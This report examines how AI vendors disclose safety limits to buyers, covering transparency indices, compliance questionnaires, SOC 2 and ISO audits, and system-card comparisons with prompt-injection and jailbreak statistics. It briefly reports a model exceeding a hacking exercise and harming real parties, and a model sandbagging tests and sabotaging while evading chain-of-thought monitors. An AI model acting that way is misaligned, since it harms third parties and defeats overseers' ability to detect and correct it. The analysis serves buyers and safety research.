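| Results of tests of the model's abilities | 12 |
| Results of tests for risks, published at release | 4 |
| A list of the safeguards it added after the main training | 8 |
| Which safeguard addresses which risk | 5 |
| Results showing how well the safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating those safeguard tests | 0 |

Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published results on how well their safeguards work. From the other ten companies, an engineer could learn at most that a safeguard existed and which risk it was meant to address. Wan and colleagues suggest that incentives explain the gap between the first two rows, because good ability scores help sell a product, while publishing risks can help someone sue the company.

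Companies that mainly sell to other businesses scored higher than those that sell to consumers. Three of the four business-focused companies (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) had the highest scores, while the fourth, Amazon, scored 39. This pattern would fit the economic models, because business buyers have engineers who can check claims. But all four also wrote their own reports, and companies that did so scored considerably higher. A sample of 13 companies is too small to separate the two explanations.

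The average was 58 in 2024, but much of the fall since then could be due to changes in the scoring. The researchers introduced 55 new indicators, made several others stricter and kept only nine unchanged. They also added companies such as xAI and Alibaba, which scored low. Stanford University (2025) likewise tells readers to keep the new criteria in mind. Cases where a company stopped publishing something it used to disclose are better evidence of decline. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025.

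The index has two other weaknesses for a buyer. Companies earn points for disclosure regardless of its content, so a company gets the same point whether it reports that its safeguard works well or badly. The index also counts answers that companies wrote specifically for the researchers, which a buyer who reads only the system card may never see.

### Following up on promises to the White House

In 2023, the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust, and Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the wording of the commitments, such as whether a company reports the limitations of its models. The researchers searched documents the companies had published up to December 31, 2024, and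 gave a company a point when they found enough evidence that it had met an indicator.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3% and Apple last with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. They averaged 17% there, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

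A zero means that the researchers didn't find enough public evidence, and most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish any. Companies also have better reasons to keep quiet about security than about other subjects. Wang and colleagues gave IBM 0% for protecting model weights, but IBM met the indicator on preventing model theft in the 2025 transparency index. It may have improved its security in between, or only published more about it. IBM also lets anyone download the weights of its flagship model, so it has less to protect from theft. Wan and colleagues report that their index led some companies to publish security measures for the first time, so a lack of safeguards probably doesn't explain all of the earlier silence.

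### Do safety scores measure safety?

A claim can be fully documented and still measure the wrong thing. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, investigated whether popular safety benchmarks measured anything beyond a model's general ability. They used "safetywashing" for presenting improvements in ability as improvements in safety, which is one way to make a product look safer without making it safer. Their method had three steps:

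1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions, and put all the tests on the same scale.
2. They combined the 12 scores into one. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the scores on which the models differ most. If B is the table of scaled scores and PC₁ the list of weights, the ability score of model i is (B · PC₁)ᵢ. This single number captured 70.8% of the variation among the chat models.
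3. They ranked the models by ability and by their score on each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched. Identical rankings give a correlation of 100%, unrelated ones about 0%, and opposite ones −100%.

For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. Ren and colleagues also examined two benchmarks that researchers used to measure alignment with human preferences. MT-Bench, in which a language model grades conversations, had a correlation of 78.7% with general ability. Chatbot Arena, in which users vote for the better of two answers, had a correlation of 62.1%. Both therefore behaved much like ordinary ability tests. The computing power used to train a model predicted its scores on them about as well as general ability did.

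Vendors can therefore easily mislead without lying. A vendor could switch to a larger model, score higher on such a benchmark, and tell executives that the product had become safer. The claim would be easy to verify, so it could do well in an audit like Mahule's or Chaudhury's.

A safety score can still be meaningful when the correlation is high, because a more capable model may really make fewer accidental mistakes. The broker doesn't care whether its assistant misreads fewer emails because of safety research or because the model is bigger. The correlation matters more to someone who wants to know whether a developer's safety work is having an effect. As Ren and colleagues note, a low correlation isn't evidence that a benchmark is good, because a test that measured nothing would also have one.

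The study's models ranged from very small ones to some of the best open models of early 2024. Correlations tend to be higher across such a wide range than among the few top models a buyer would choose between today, so the exact percentages are mostly of historical interest.

Ren and colleagues recommended that the makers of safety benchmarks publish their benchmarks' correlation with general ability. None of the 100 indicators in the 2025 transparency index covers this. But recent system cards include safety results that clearly don't just follow ability. Mythos 5 was the most capable model Anthropic had trained, but it did slightly worse than Mythos Preview on the alignment assessment and got worse on self-harm. A developer that reported only benchmarks like MT-Bench would probably have reported only improvements.

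### Motive, readers and truth

Scoring a document shows whether a company published something, but seldom why it didn't. Some companies that declined to take part in the 2025 index told Wan and colleagues why. One didn't consider itself an AI developer, another thought this kind of transparency was inappropriate for companies that sell to businesses, and a third said its team was too busy. If the researchers had scored them on public information alone, all three would have looked the same as a company hiding a bad result.

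The scores also don't measure what readers believe. An engineer who turns to page 129 of the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card finds the AISI result, while one who reads only the first few pages comes away with too good an impression. Grading the card can't show which kind of reader is more common.

A grader also can't find a fault that isn't in the document. On August 4, 2026, eight weeks after the card came out, AISI published a report on a hacking exercise in which Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and tested it without the cybersecurity safeguards that come with Fable 5, so the incident isn't evidence that those safeguards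 fail. It is evidence about the underlying model, though, and readers of the June card could not have known about it.

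## What compliance officers receive: questionnaires, certificates and security whitepapers

The insurance broker's compliance officer relies on questionnaires and audit reports rather than the system card. Vendors often share their questionnaire answers only with the customer, so the answers are hard to study. US local governments are an exception because they keep a shared collection of completed questionnaires.

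### What 39 vendors told local governments

The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments formed in 2023, wrote the AI FactSheet so that its members could ask every vendor the same 23 open-ended questions. More than 600 public-sector organizations now belong to the coalition, and vendors have to submit a FactSheet to join. The coalition keeps a searchable public registry of completed forms, which also serves as a marketplace. Its reviewers mainly check that forms are complete, so each government has to judge the quality of the answers itself.

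Kuehnert and colleagues analysed the 39 FactSheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025, including some that aren't public. Two researchers independently scored each form on four subjects: intended use, governance, training data and testing. They used a three-point scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, on which 1 means little or no relevant information and 3 means substantial detail. The scores measure how much vendors disclosed, and the researchers didn't check whether the disclosures were true. They also interviewed ten public officials in addition to the nine people from vendors, for about 20 hours in total.

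Vendors did best on intended use, where 16 of the 39 got the top score. Many explained clearly what their product was for, such as helping staff process permits or detecting urban blight. They did much worse on training data, where 22 got the lowest score with answers such as "collected with proprietary methods". On performance, 21 vendors gave no results, and 18 of them mentioned a measure, such as accuracy, without giving a number for it.

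The FactSheet's question on performance covers which measures the vendor uses, how well the product currently does on them, and how a user can monitor it after deployment. The scale set these requirements for each score:

| Score | What the answer contains | A real answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about testing, or reassurance without specifics | A chatbot for office staff "demonstrates high accuracy based on internal validation tests" |
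| 2 | Some information, such as results without the method | A chatbot for office staff has a precision of 79.5%, against a target of 90% |
| 3 | Method and results, who ran the tests, and when the vendor repeats them | None of the 39 vendors gave one |

The vendor that reported 79.5% was measuring whether answers were correct and addressed the question, so about one answer in five fell short. The vendor disclosed this, along with a target it hadn't reached. A city still can't tell from this whether its staff's questions would be easier or harder than the ones in the test. The answer that scored 1 may well look better to a busy reader, because "high accuracy" doesn't reveal any shortcomings.

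For the broker's email filter, an answer that deserved a 3 might read: "In September, an outside firm sent the assistant 250 emails with instructions hidden in the text and 250 with instructions hidden in an attachment. The assistant followed 5 of the instructions in the text and 50 of those in attachments. We repeat the test whenever we change the model." Nobody wrote anything similar, and lack of space probably isn't the reason, since vendors type their FactSheet answers into open text boxes.

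Several vendors answered the question about performance with business results. One reported a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time" and tasks that took only a few minutes. A city deciding whether to buy the product would want to know this, but these figures don't measure how often the reports contain mistakes, and an inaccurate tool could save just as much time. The form's wording is part of the problem, because "performance" can mean either business results or accuracy, and a salesperson will naturally choose the meaning that helps the sale.

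An answer could score well on intended use by describing what the product is for, even if the vendor wasn't candid about the product's limits. About the conditions in which a product works badly, one vendor replied that outcomes "totally depend on the use case", and another mentioned "edge cases" without defining them. An official can at least use such an answer to ask a better question.

Compliance staff probably get less information than engineers do, but comparing these forms with the big AI developers' system cards doesn't show that vendors tailor their claims, because the documents differ in both their intended readers and the size of the companies that produce them. All nine vendor interviewees worked at companies with 200 employees or fewer, and a company of that size may never have run the tests reported in a system card. Showing tailoring would require comparing a FactSheet with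 what the same vendor told its customers' engineers.

### Why the answers are thin

Vendors gave Kuehnert and colleagues several reasons for disclosing little. One was public records law, which lets people request documents that a government holds, so a vendor's answers could reach a competitor. "Everything's FOIAed", one vendor complained, referring to the US Freedom of Information Act. Another wouldn't disclose its methods because "that's our edge". Small companies without much legal staff worried about this most.

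Fear of copying is a good explanation for why vendors keep prompts and fine-tuning (extra training that adapts a model to a task) secret. It is a weaker one for why they leave out error rates, which give a competitor almost no help in building the product. But a competitor could quote a bad error rate in its own sales pitch, which would deter even a vendor with nothing worth copying from publishing one.

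Lack of access was another reason for vendors who build on another company's model. Several suggested that the form should offer standard answers for popular models, because "everyone is using GPT". Others used the form to state where their responsibility ended. They pointed out that results depend on the customer's data and on how staff write prompts, which may be true but leaves the buyer without a figure from anyone.

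Vendors were also open about treating the FactSheet as advertising. The registry is public, and a form may be the first thing a potential customer reads about a product. One vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it, and a marketing lead wanted more room to show how the company's product differed from competitors'. The forms contain plenty of sales language, including promises to "revolutionize government operations". A compliance officer looking for answers to due-diligence questions may therefore be reading what the vendor considered advertising.

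Buyers are part of the reason vendors disclose little. The city finance specialist who didn't want to get technical said that what mattered was "does it solve the problem". An official like that gives a vendor no reason to document its product's error rate. Other officials wanted more detail, particularly about training data and the risks to women and people of color, but both sides acknowledged that many agencies lack staff who could interpret it. Fishman and Hagerty's model predicts that sellers won't disclose under these conditions.

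Vendors seem to disclose more in conversation than on the form. A city privacy specialist described a vendor that gave an honest but imperfect answer because it "felt safe in the relationship" and knew the question wasn't a trap. One vendor found that sharing more with state and local governments led to better opportunities. Kuehnert and colleagues therefore recommend using the FactSheet to start a conversation, and advise governments against basing a technical evaluation on it. They also suggest pilots, independent audits and letting governments share their experiences with vendors they have already used.

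The study offers only limited evidence about vendors' motives. Kuehnert and colleagues state that they don't infer intentions from the forms. The interviews are better evidence, but they record only the reasons that nine people were willing to give researchers. Interviewees may find it easier to cite fear of competitors than to admit that their product doesn't work very well. All nine came from companies involved with a coalition that promotes disclosure, so vendors who avoid such groups may have other motives.

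### A questionnaire with yes/no questions

Private companies often use questionnaires that give vendors less room to change the subject than open questions do. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has long published one for cloud services, and its *Cloud Controls Matrix v4* page describes the questions as "yes/no". In June 2026 it released version 1.1 of an extension for AI, the *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1*.

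The AI questions correspond to entries in the association's AI Controls Matrix, a list of 247 control objectives in 18 areas of security, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026). Control objectives are things a company should have in place, and Tripwire, a security company, mentions regular assessments of an AI system's impact, checks for bias, and requirements that the company can explain what its system does. The matrix also assigns obligations to each company in the supply chain. This would help the broker, whose vendor and AI developer could otherwise each assume the other was responsible for the filter.

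According to the association's *AICM and AI-CAIQ FAQ*, a vendor can use the questionnaire to assess itself, or a buyer can use it to evaluate a vendor. *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes how the vendor can then publish its answers in a public registry as a "Level 1" self-assessment. A buyer who finds a vendor in the registry should check the level, because a self-assessment is the vendor's own account.

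To see what a yes/no question can miss, suppose that the broker asks, "Do you screen incoming content for instructions aimed at the model?" (This question is made up in the style of such forms.) The vendor has a filter, so it can truthfully answer yes even though one in five attacks in attachments gets through. A vendor whose filter stopped every attack would give the same answer. For the yes to mean much, the compliance officer would need some evidence with it:

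- which kinds of content the filter covers, such as email text, images and attachments
- the latest attack success rate for each kind, with the date of the test and the name of the tester
- whether the filter belongs to the vendor or to the AI developer, and who gets told when it changes
- what the assistant can do if an attack succeeds, such as sending an email without approval

The questionnaire format lets a compliance officer compare ten vendors in an afternoon, and a vendor with no filter can't avoid the question by citing how much time its product saves. A "yes" is also easier to prove false than a vague paragraph, which matters if a dispute reaches court. The association intends its AI questionnaire to document how a service implements the controls, so a careful vendor can explain that its filter is weaker on attachments, though a vendor in a hurry can just write "yes, see our SOC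 2 report".

### What the auditors examine

Many buyers accept a SOC 2 report as the answer to their security questions. Underhill (2026) reports in *SOC 2 Compliance Is Reshaping Enterprise Procurement* that large companies increasingly rely on these audits when evaluating a vendor's security. SOC 2 and the two ISO standards that AI vendors most often advertise cover different things, but in each case the vendor has considerable control over the scope.

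| Document | Subject of the audit | Auditor | How the vendor shapes the scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2, type 1 | The design of controls on one date | An accounting firm | Chooses the system and any categories beyond security |
| SOC 2, type 2 | The design of controls and how well they worked over a period | An accounting firm | Chooses the system, the period and any categories beyond security |
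| ISO 27001 | How the company manages information security | A certification company | Chooses the products, offices and teams, and justifies leaving out controls |
| ISO 42001 | How the company manages its AI systems | A certification company | Chooses the AI systems and activities, and justifies leaving out controls |

The criteria for a SOC 2 audit come from the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, and fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is compulsory. The company describes its system and controls, and the accountants auditing it give an opinion on whether the description is fair and the controls meet the criteria. For a type 2 report, they test whether the controls worked over six to twelve months, according to 7ASecurity's *SOC 2 Compliance* (2026).

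Suppose the broker's vendor has a control that lets only two named managers approve changes to the email filter. For a type 1 report, the accountants would check that this control exists on, say, June 30 and that it makes sense. For a type 2 report, they might pick 25 changes made between January and June and look for a manager's approval of each one. Neither check tests the filter against attacks, so the vendor could have all 25 approvals and a filter that misses one attack in five.

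Processing integrity comes closest to covering a product's behavior, because it concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately. A vendor could include it and set a target of its own choosing for the accuracy of the assistant's replies, but it doesn't have to.

The accountants also have some discretion. Each criterion comes with "points of focus", examples of what to consider. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that a company's controls needn't address every one. The company and its auditor decide together whether the controls materially meet the criterion. Some flexibility is sensible, because a company with 12 employees doesn't need the same board structure as a bank. But it also means two vendors with clean SOC 2 reports may have had quite different audits.

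A full SOC 2 type 2 report lists the accountants' tests and the exceptions, meaning the cases where a control failed. It can also include controls that the customer must run for the vendor's own controls to work. If the vendor rents its model from an AI developer, the report may list the developer as a supplier and leave the developer's controls out of the audit. All of this matters to the broker, but none of it appears in a "SOC 2 compliant" badge on a sales page. Companies can also freely publish a SOC 3 report, an official short version that omits the detailed tests and results.

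ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A company has to identify its security risks, decide what to do about them and keep checking that its measures work. The standard comes with 93 reference controls, and the company lists which it uses and justifies leaving out the rest. Certificates normally last three years, with smaller audits in between. Each certificate lists the activities it covers, so the compliance officer can check whether it covers the AI assistant or only the vendor's hosting.

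ISO 42001 applies the same approach to AI, and it comes closer to what the broker wants to know. Under the standard, published in 2023, companies can get a certificate for having a working system to assess AI risks, consider the effects on people, and plan how to test their products. But the standard doesn't set a maximum attack success rate. The company defines its own tests and decides what result is good enough, and the auditors examine how it makes and follows those decisions. A vendor that had carefully documented why it accepted a 20% failure rate on attachments could in principle get the certificate.

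The certificate is still useful to the compliance officer, because a company that has one should have test criteria and results in writing, and he can ask for them.

Auditors are trying to adapt SOC 2 reports to AI. The SOC 2 criteria derive from a general framework for internal control, and Baker Tilly's *AI controls for SOC 2 reports* explains how companies can fit AI risks into it. In October 2026, the AICPA published a draft revision of the criteria and asked for comments by January 15, 2027 (O'Bannon, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, 2026). KPMG expects the revised criteria to cover emerging technologies such as AI. A separate AICPA proposal in November concerns how vendors describe their systems in the report (O'Bannon, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*, 2026).

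The AICPA has also worked with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company on a new certification for AI systems and agents. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from such systems. How much it would help the broker depends on whether the reviewers attack the product themselves and whether customers can see the results.

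### What whitepapers and trust portals leave unanswered

A security whitepaper is the vendor's own description of how it protects a product and its customers' data. It typically covers where the data is stored, how the vendor encrypts it, which employees can see it, how long the vendor keeps it, and which audits the vendor has had. For AI products, it usually also covers whether the vendor trains models on customers' data. Vendors often put these papers on their trust portals next to the certificates.

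HubSpot, which sells software for managing customer relationships, is a good example of what this kind of documentation covers. Its Breeze product lets companies build AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined its public documentation in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. The table lists their findings beside the questions a buyer like the broker might ask.

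| Buyer's question | What HubSpot's public documentation provides |
|---|---|
| Does the company meet recognized security and privacy standards? | Yes, it lists SOC 2, GDPR and HIPAA, among others |
| Has anyone tried to break in? | Yes, the security firm PacketLabs ran a penetration test |
| How did PacketLabs test the product, and what did it find? | No methods or results |
| Does anything protect the model itself? | Yes, a layer called PurpleLlama |
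| Does a person have to approve the agent's actions? | By default, though agents that start automatically can run without approval |
| How often does the agent do something harmful? | No safety test results |

The buyer learns a fair amount about who can access what. Breeze limits its agents mainly by restricting their tools and applying the permissions of each user's role. It also works mostly inside the company's own databases, which reduces the damage a mistake can do outside. For some purchases, these limits matter more than a filter's success rate, because they can prevent an agent from sending emails at all.

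In a penetration test, security experts try to break into a system, for instance by stealing a password or exploiting a bug. They might not try to manipulate the AI with hidden instructions, but a compliance officer can easily assume they did. Without seeing the methods and results, a customer can't tell which kind of attack PacketLabs tried or whether it worked.

Staufer and colleagues used public sources to fill in the same 45 items for each of 30 widely used agents, as of December 31, 2025. A second person checked every entry, and the companies had four weeks to correct mistakes. Only four companies sent substantive comments. The researchers didn't test the products.

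| What the researchers found in public | Products, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| At least one compliance standard, such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001 | 25 |
| A program for outsiders to report security flaws | 18 |
| Results of tests of the agent's abilities | 9 |
| Results of the company's own safety tests | 5 |
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |
| Testing by an outside party | 3 |

Of the 30 products, 25 had a compliance standard and 25 had no results from the company's own safety tests, so at least 20 had the standard without the results. A compliance officer who collects certificates will therefore often have no evidence about how the agent behaves. Staufer and colleagues found that makers of business software mostly define safety as compliance and data security, whereas the large AI developers publish system cards about misuse and catastrophic risks. Customers may not notice that the two groups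 use "safety" to mean different things.

These figures probably overstate the gap somewhat. The researchers counted only information about the agent, not the underlying model, so Anthropic's system card did not count for a product built on Claude. An agent can still fail in ways the model's card doesn't cover, because its tools and permissions differ. Vendors may also show customers test results under a confidentiality agreement, which the researchers could not count.

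Agents for businesses had the most gaps, with information missing for 66% of their safety items, against 44% for chat products. Companies that sell to businesses scored higher in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, but that index mostly covers companies that develop their own models, and it awards points on many subjects besides safety. Most makers of business agents build on someone else's model and leave many of the safeguards to customers, some of whom presumably don't realize they are responsible for them.

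Certificates are probably more common than safety results because the market for them is well established. Buyers know to ask for SOC 2, accounting firms know how to audit it, and the vendor can keep the details confidential. As Kuehnert and colleagues note, no comparable certificates exist for a model's behavior or bias, so buyers depend on what vendors volunteer. A vendor can therefore produce 15 pages on encryption and one line on the model without intending to hide anything.

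Staufer and colleagues suggest that the selective reporting is a weaker form of safetywashing. That label is only partly fair for certificates, because controls on who can access customers' data do make a product safer in one respect, and an insurance broker has a lot of data to protect. The label fits better when a customer asks how the assistant handles hidden instructions and the vendor replies with its SOC 2 report.

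### When the audit itself is in doubt

The discussion so far assumes that the auditors did their work. In March 2026, an anonymous writer accused Delve, a startup whose software helps companies prepare for audits, of producing false evidence, writing auditors' conclusions for them, and using firms that approved reports without proper checks (deepdelver, *Delve*, 2026). The allegations covered both SOC 2 and ISO 27001, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026).

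Delve denied issuing fake reports. According to TechInformed, it said that it doesn't conduct audits, that independent licensed auditors issue all final reports, and that customers can bring their own auditor. Four days later, it offered its customers free repeat audits and penetration tests. The offer is weak evidence either way, since Delve could have made it to reassure worried customers or because it knew it had a problem.

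The accusations affected at least one AI supplier. LiteLLM makes a gateway, software that connects a company's applications to many different AI models. Its page for business customers advertised SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certification, and another page offered the reports to enterprise-plan customers on request. TechCrunch then reported that Delve had handled the earlier certification. On March 30, LiteLLM announced that it would get certified again with Vanta, another compliance company, and its chief executive wrote that it was looking for independent auditors (Dholakia, in *LiteLLM + Vanta*). *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*, a later notice from LiteLLM, directs customers to the company's trust portal for the new report.

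None of this shows that LiteLLM's security was poor. But a customer who had relied on the old certificate had less evidence than it thought, and couldn't tell from the sales page how much work supported the claim. The claim was public, but only some customers could request the report that might have raised doubts about it.

The AICPA has a related worry about accounting firms that rely too much on compliance software. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes the danger that a firm's reports for different clients contain identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. Such audits violate professional standards, because a hospital's software supplier and an AI startup don't face the same risks. Here the problem is too little tailoring, since standard text suggests that the auditor didn't adapt the work to each vendor.

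Other accountants review the work of accounting firms in the AICPA's peer review program every three years, according to the AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). In May 2026, the AICPA warned reviewers that looking at one SOC 2 audit often isn't enough to find copied work. Reviewers who see warning signs, such as an implausibly short timetable, may now compare about five audits by different partners. From June, AICPA staff also planned to contact the leaders of these reviews early on. A firm reviewed in spring 2026 may not face the new checks until 2029, and its reports will look the same as other firms' in the meantime.

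The compliance officer can do a small version of this check himself by comparing the SOC 2 reports he probably has from several vendors. If two unrelated companies' reports have the same risks, sample sizes and wording, he should call the auditor. In *The Delve Scandal*, the lawyer Lazzarotti also warns companies against treating a SOC 2 report as a box to tick. Even with an honest report, the compliance officer would still have to ask the vendor how many attacks in attachments get through.

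## One product described in several documents

A reader has to compare several of a vendor's documents about the same product to see whether the vendor tells engineers about a limit that it doesn't mention to executives.

The comparison below does this on a small scale for Anthropic's Claude Fable models and for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. For each company, it pairs the summary that opens a system card with a public page written for customers:

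- For Anthropic, the summary comes from the June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the customer page is Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the sales page for the November version.
- For OpenAI, the summary is the safety overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and the customer page is OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post that told users what to expect two days before the launch.

The comparison tracks three limits that matter to a buyer like the insurance broker: hidden instructions sometimes get past the defences, people can sometimes get around the safeguards against misuse, and the safeguards sometimes interrupt legitimate work. It doesn't cover Google's products or the vendors' trust portals. Four documents can show how a limit gets left out, but not how often. Anthropic's two documents also describe versions released five months apart, so the company may have improved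 a safeguard in between.

### Three limits in four documents

In the table, "kept" means the reader learns about the limit in useful detail, and "shortened" means the reader learns only part of it. "Contradicted" would mean the reader is led to believe the opposite.

| Limit | Fable 5 card, summary | Fable 5.2 sales page | Astra card, overview | Astra preview post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions sometimes get through | Shortened | Absent | Absent | Absent |
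| People can get around the misuse safeguards | Kept | Absent | Absent | Kept |
| Safeguards interrupt legitimate work | Shortened | Kept | Absent | Kept |

None of the documents contradicts a limit. The customer pages kept a limit in three of six cases, while the card summaries did so in only one. One would expect the opposite if vendors told only engineers about the limits. But engineers can also read the body of each card, which has much more detail than the summary.

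In the body of its June card, Anthropic reports a prompt injection test in which attackers hid instructions in web pages that Mythos 5 was browsing. With the safeguards then in use, 6.5% of the attempts succeeded, against 2.0% for Mythos Preview and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic then built new safeguards that stopped every attack in the test, and it was still planning to deploy them when the card came out. The summary leaves out this test and says the model resists attacks about as well as the two older ones. That nearly contradicts the test results, since attackers succeeded 13 times as often against Mythos 5 as against Opus 4.8. The claim better fits the model with the new safeguards, which customers didn't have yet.

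Prompt injection is the most important of the three limits for the broker. The Fable 5.2 sales page doesn't mention it, though the page refers readers to the system card for safety results. OpenAI's card reports that Astra withstood 99.79% of hidden-instruction attacks, up from 96.23%, while the overview only calls Astra "significantly more robust" than its predecessor. The preview post doesn't cover prompt injection either, but this is less surprising because the post is mostly about cybersecurity.

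Anthropic says in the card's summary that breaking the model's cybersecurity safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". The card later says that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of getting at the model's biological capabilities, for example by stealing the model. The sales page calls the safeguards "robust" and doesn't mention that they can fail. It does explain why they exist, saying that people could misuse the model for wide-reaching cyberattacks or to build bioweapons.

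OpenAI's preview post reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for the previous model. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. Readers of the post can work out that 8.5% of the requests got past Astra's own refusals, though other safeguards might have caught them. The card's overview describes the same improvement without a number.

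The customer pages did best on interruptions. Anthropic warns on the sales page that its safeguards send "many queries" about cybersecurity and biology to less capable models. It names those models and tells affected teams how to apply for looser safeguards. The page gives no rate, but Anthropic reported in its June launch post for Fable 5 that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch to another model, as quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. That is an average over all users, so a virologist might see switches far more often than a novelist.

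Vendors have good reason to be candid about interruptions because customers will notice them in the first week, whereas a successful prompt injection may go unnoticed for months. The pattern fits the economic theory that sellers are more honest about what buyers can check, but two companies are far too few to confirm it.

### Limits that the card states and the post omits

For another of Astra's safeguards, the preview post leaves out a limit that the card discloses, which is the pattern critics usually expect. OpenAI uses chain-of-thought monitors to stop actions that look unauthorized. In the September 1 preview post, it describes them as a way to "rapidly detect and contain" such actions and cautions that they can't replace good alignment. In the card's overview two days later, it adds that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors,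 it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got away with sabotage.

An executive who read only the preview would have learned about the monitors but not that they had become less reliable. The preview did promise more detail in the card, which followed only two days later. On launch day, OpenAI also published *Safety overview* (2026), a separate post that opens with the same text as the card's overview. Reusing the text is an easy way to keep limitations from being left out, since nobody has to rewrite the technical account for a wider audience.

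The comparisons also got stronger from one document to another. The preview calls Astra OpenAI's "most aligned model to date", and the card's overview compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The Filipino version of the launch post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, calls it the most aligned model in the world. That may be true, but comparing Astra with OpenAI's older models can't establish it. On September 9, OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of the limits of its alignment tests, adding a caveat that people who decided about Astra in the first week didn't have: observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

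Compliance officers get another version. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), OpenAI answered the standard questions in an international reporting scheme for AI developers. Asked whether it uses metrics to evaluate risk and "with what caveats", OpenAI answered that some risks are hard to quantify, that scores can go out of date as a system changes, and that an acceptable risk in one product may be high in another. It referred readers to its system cards and research for more. These caveats are sensible, but they would be true of almost any AI company and don't identify a safeguard that works badly. The answers date from April 2025, long before Astra, so they can't show what OpenAI would write about it.

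### What a 0.41% attack success rate means

Suppose Anthropic's marketing staff decided to add a line about prompt injection to a sales page. They might be tempted to use a test on coding tasks from the June card, in which hidden instructions succeeded in only 0.41% of attempts, so "blocks over 99% of attacks" would be accurate.

The number comes from a test with Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan. Shade practised on older models in 40 coding scenarios, then made 200 attempts against Mythos 5 in each one. About 33 of the 8,000 attempts succeeded. Anthropic ran the test on Mythos 5 with extra safeguards against prompt injection, and it expects Fable 5 to be about as resistant.

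The same row of results also shows that Shade succeeded at least once in 11 of the 40 scenarios, or 27.5%. Both figures describe the same attacks, measured per attempt in the first and per scenario in the second. A customer would react quite differently to "stops more than 99% of attempts" than to "the attacker eventually got into more than a quarter of the systems".

Which figure matters depends on how often someone attacks. If every attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.41%, this gives:

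| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41% |
| 10 | 4% |
| 100 | 34% |
| 1,000 | 98% |

If the broker received 20 malicious emails a week, it would face about 1,000 attacks a year. A product could block over 99% of them and still be almost certain to fail at least once that year.

These estimates are rough because real attempts aren't independent. If they were, the formula predicts that Shade would have succeeded at least once in 56% of the scenarios, or about 22 of the 40. It succeeded in 11, and its successes were concentrated in a few weak scenarios. If the broker's system resembled one of the 40 chosen at random, its risk over 100 attempts would be at most 27.5%, since the other 29 scenarios withstood all 200 attempts.

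Clustering doesn't protect customers as a group, however. An attacker who spread 1,000 attempts evenly over all 40 scenarios would still have at least a 98% chance of getting in somewhere, because each weak scenario would get 25 attempts. The estimate for a single company can therefore be too high while the estimate for all of a vendor's customers is about right or too low.

An attacker who learns from each failure will do better on the hundredth attempt than on the first, but sending the same email 1,000 times amounts to only one or two attempts. Anthropic points out that Shade could practise on the test scenarios and faced no risk of getting caught, advantages that real attackers usually lack. But the test used coding tasks, so it is weak evidence about an assistant that reads insurance claims.

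Another test in the card measured repeated attempts directly. Gray Swan selected attacks that had worked on several models and recorded how often an attacker succeeded within one attempt and within 100:

| Model | 1 attempt | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 0.1% | 4.8% |
| Mythos Preview | 0.1% | 6.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.1% | 9.6% |

Over 100 attempts, attackers succeeded twice as often against Opus 4.8 as against Mythos 5, but a sales page that used the figures for one attempt would make the three models look equally safe. If attempts were independent, attackers' 0.1% success rate against Mythos 5 on one attempt would imply about 9.5% over 100 attempts, or anywhere from 5% to 14% because the 0.1% is rounded.

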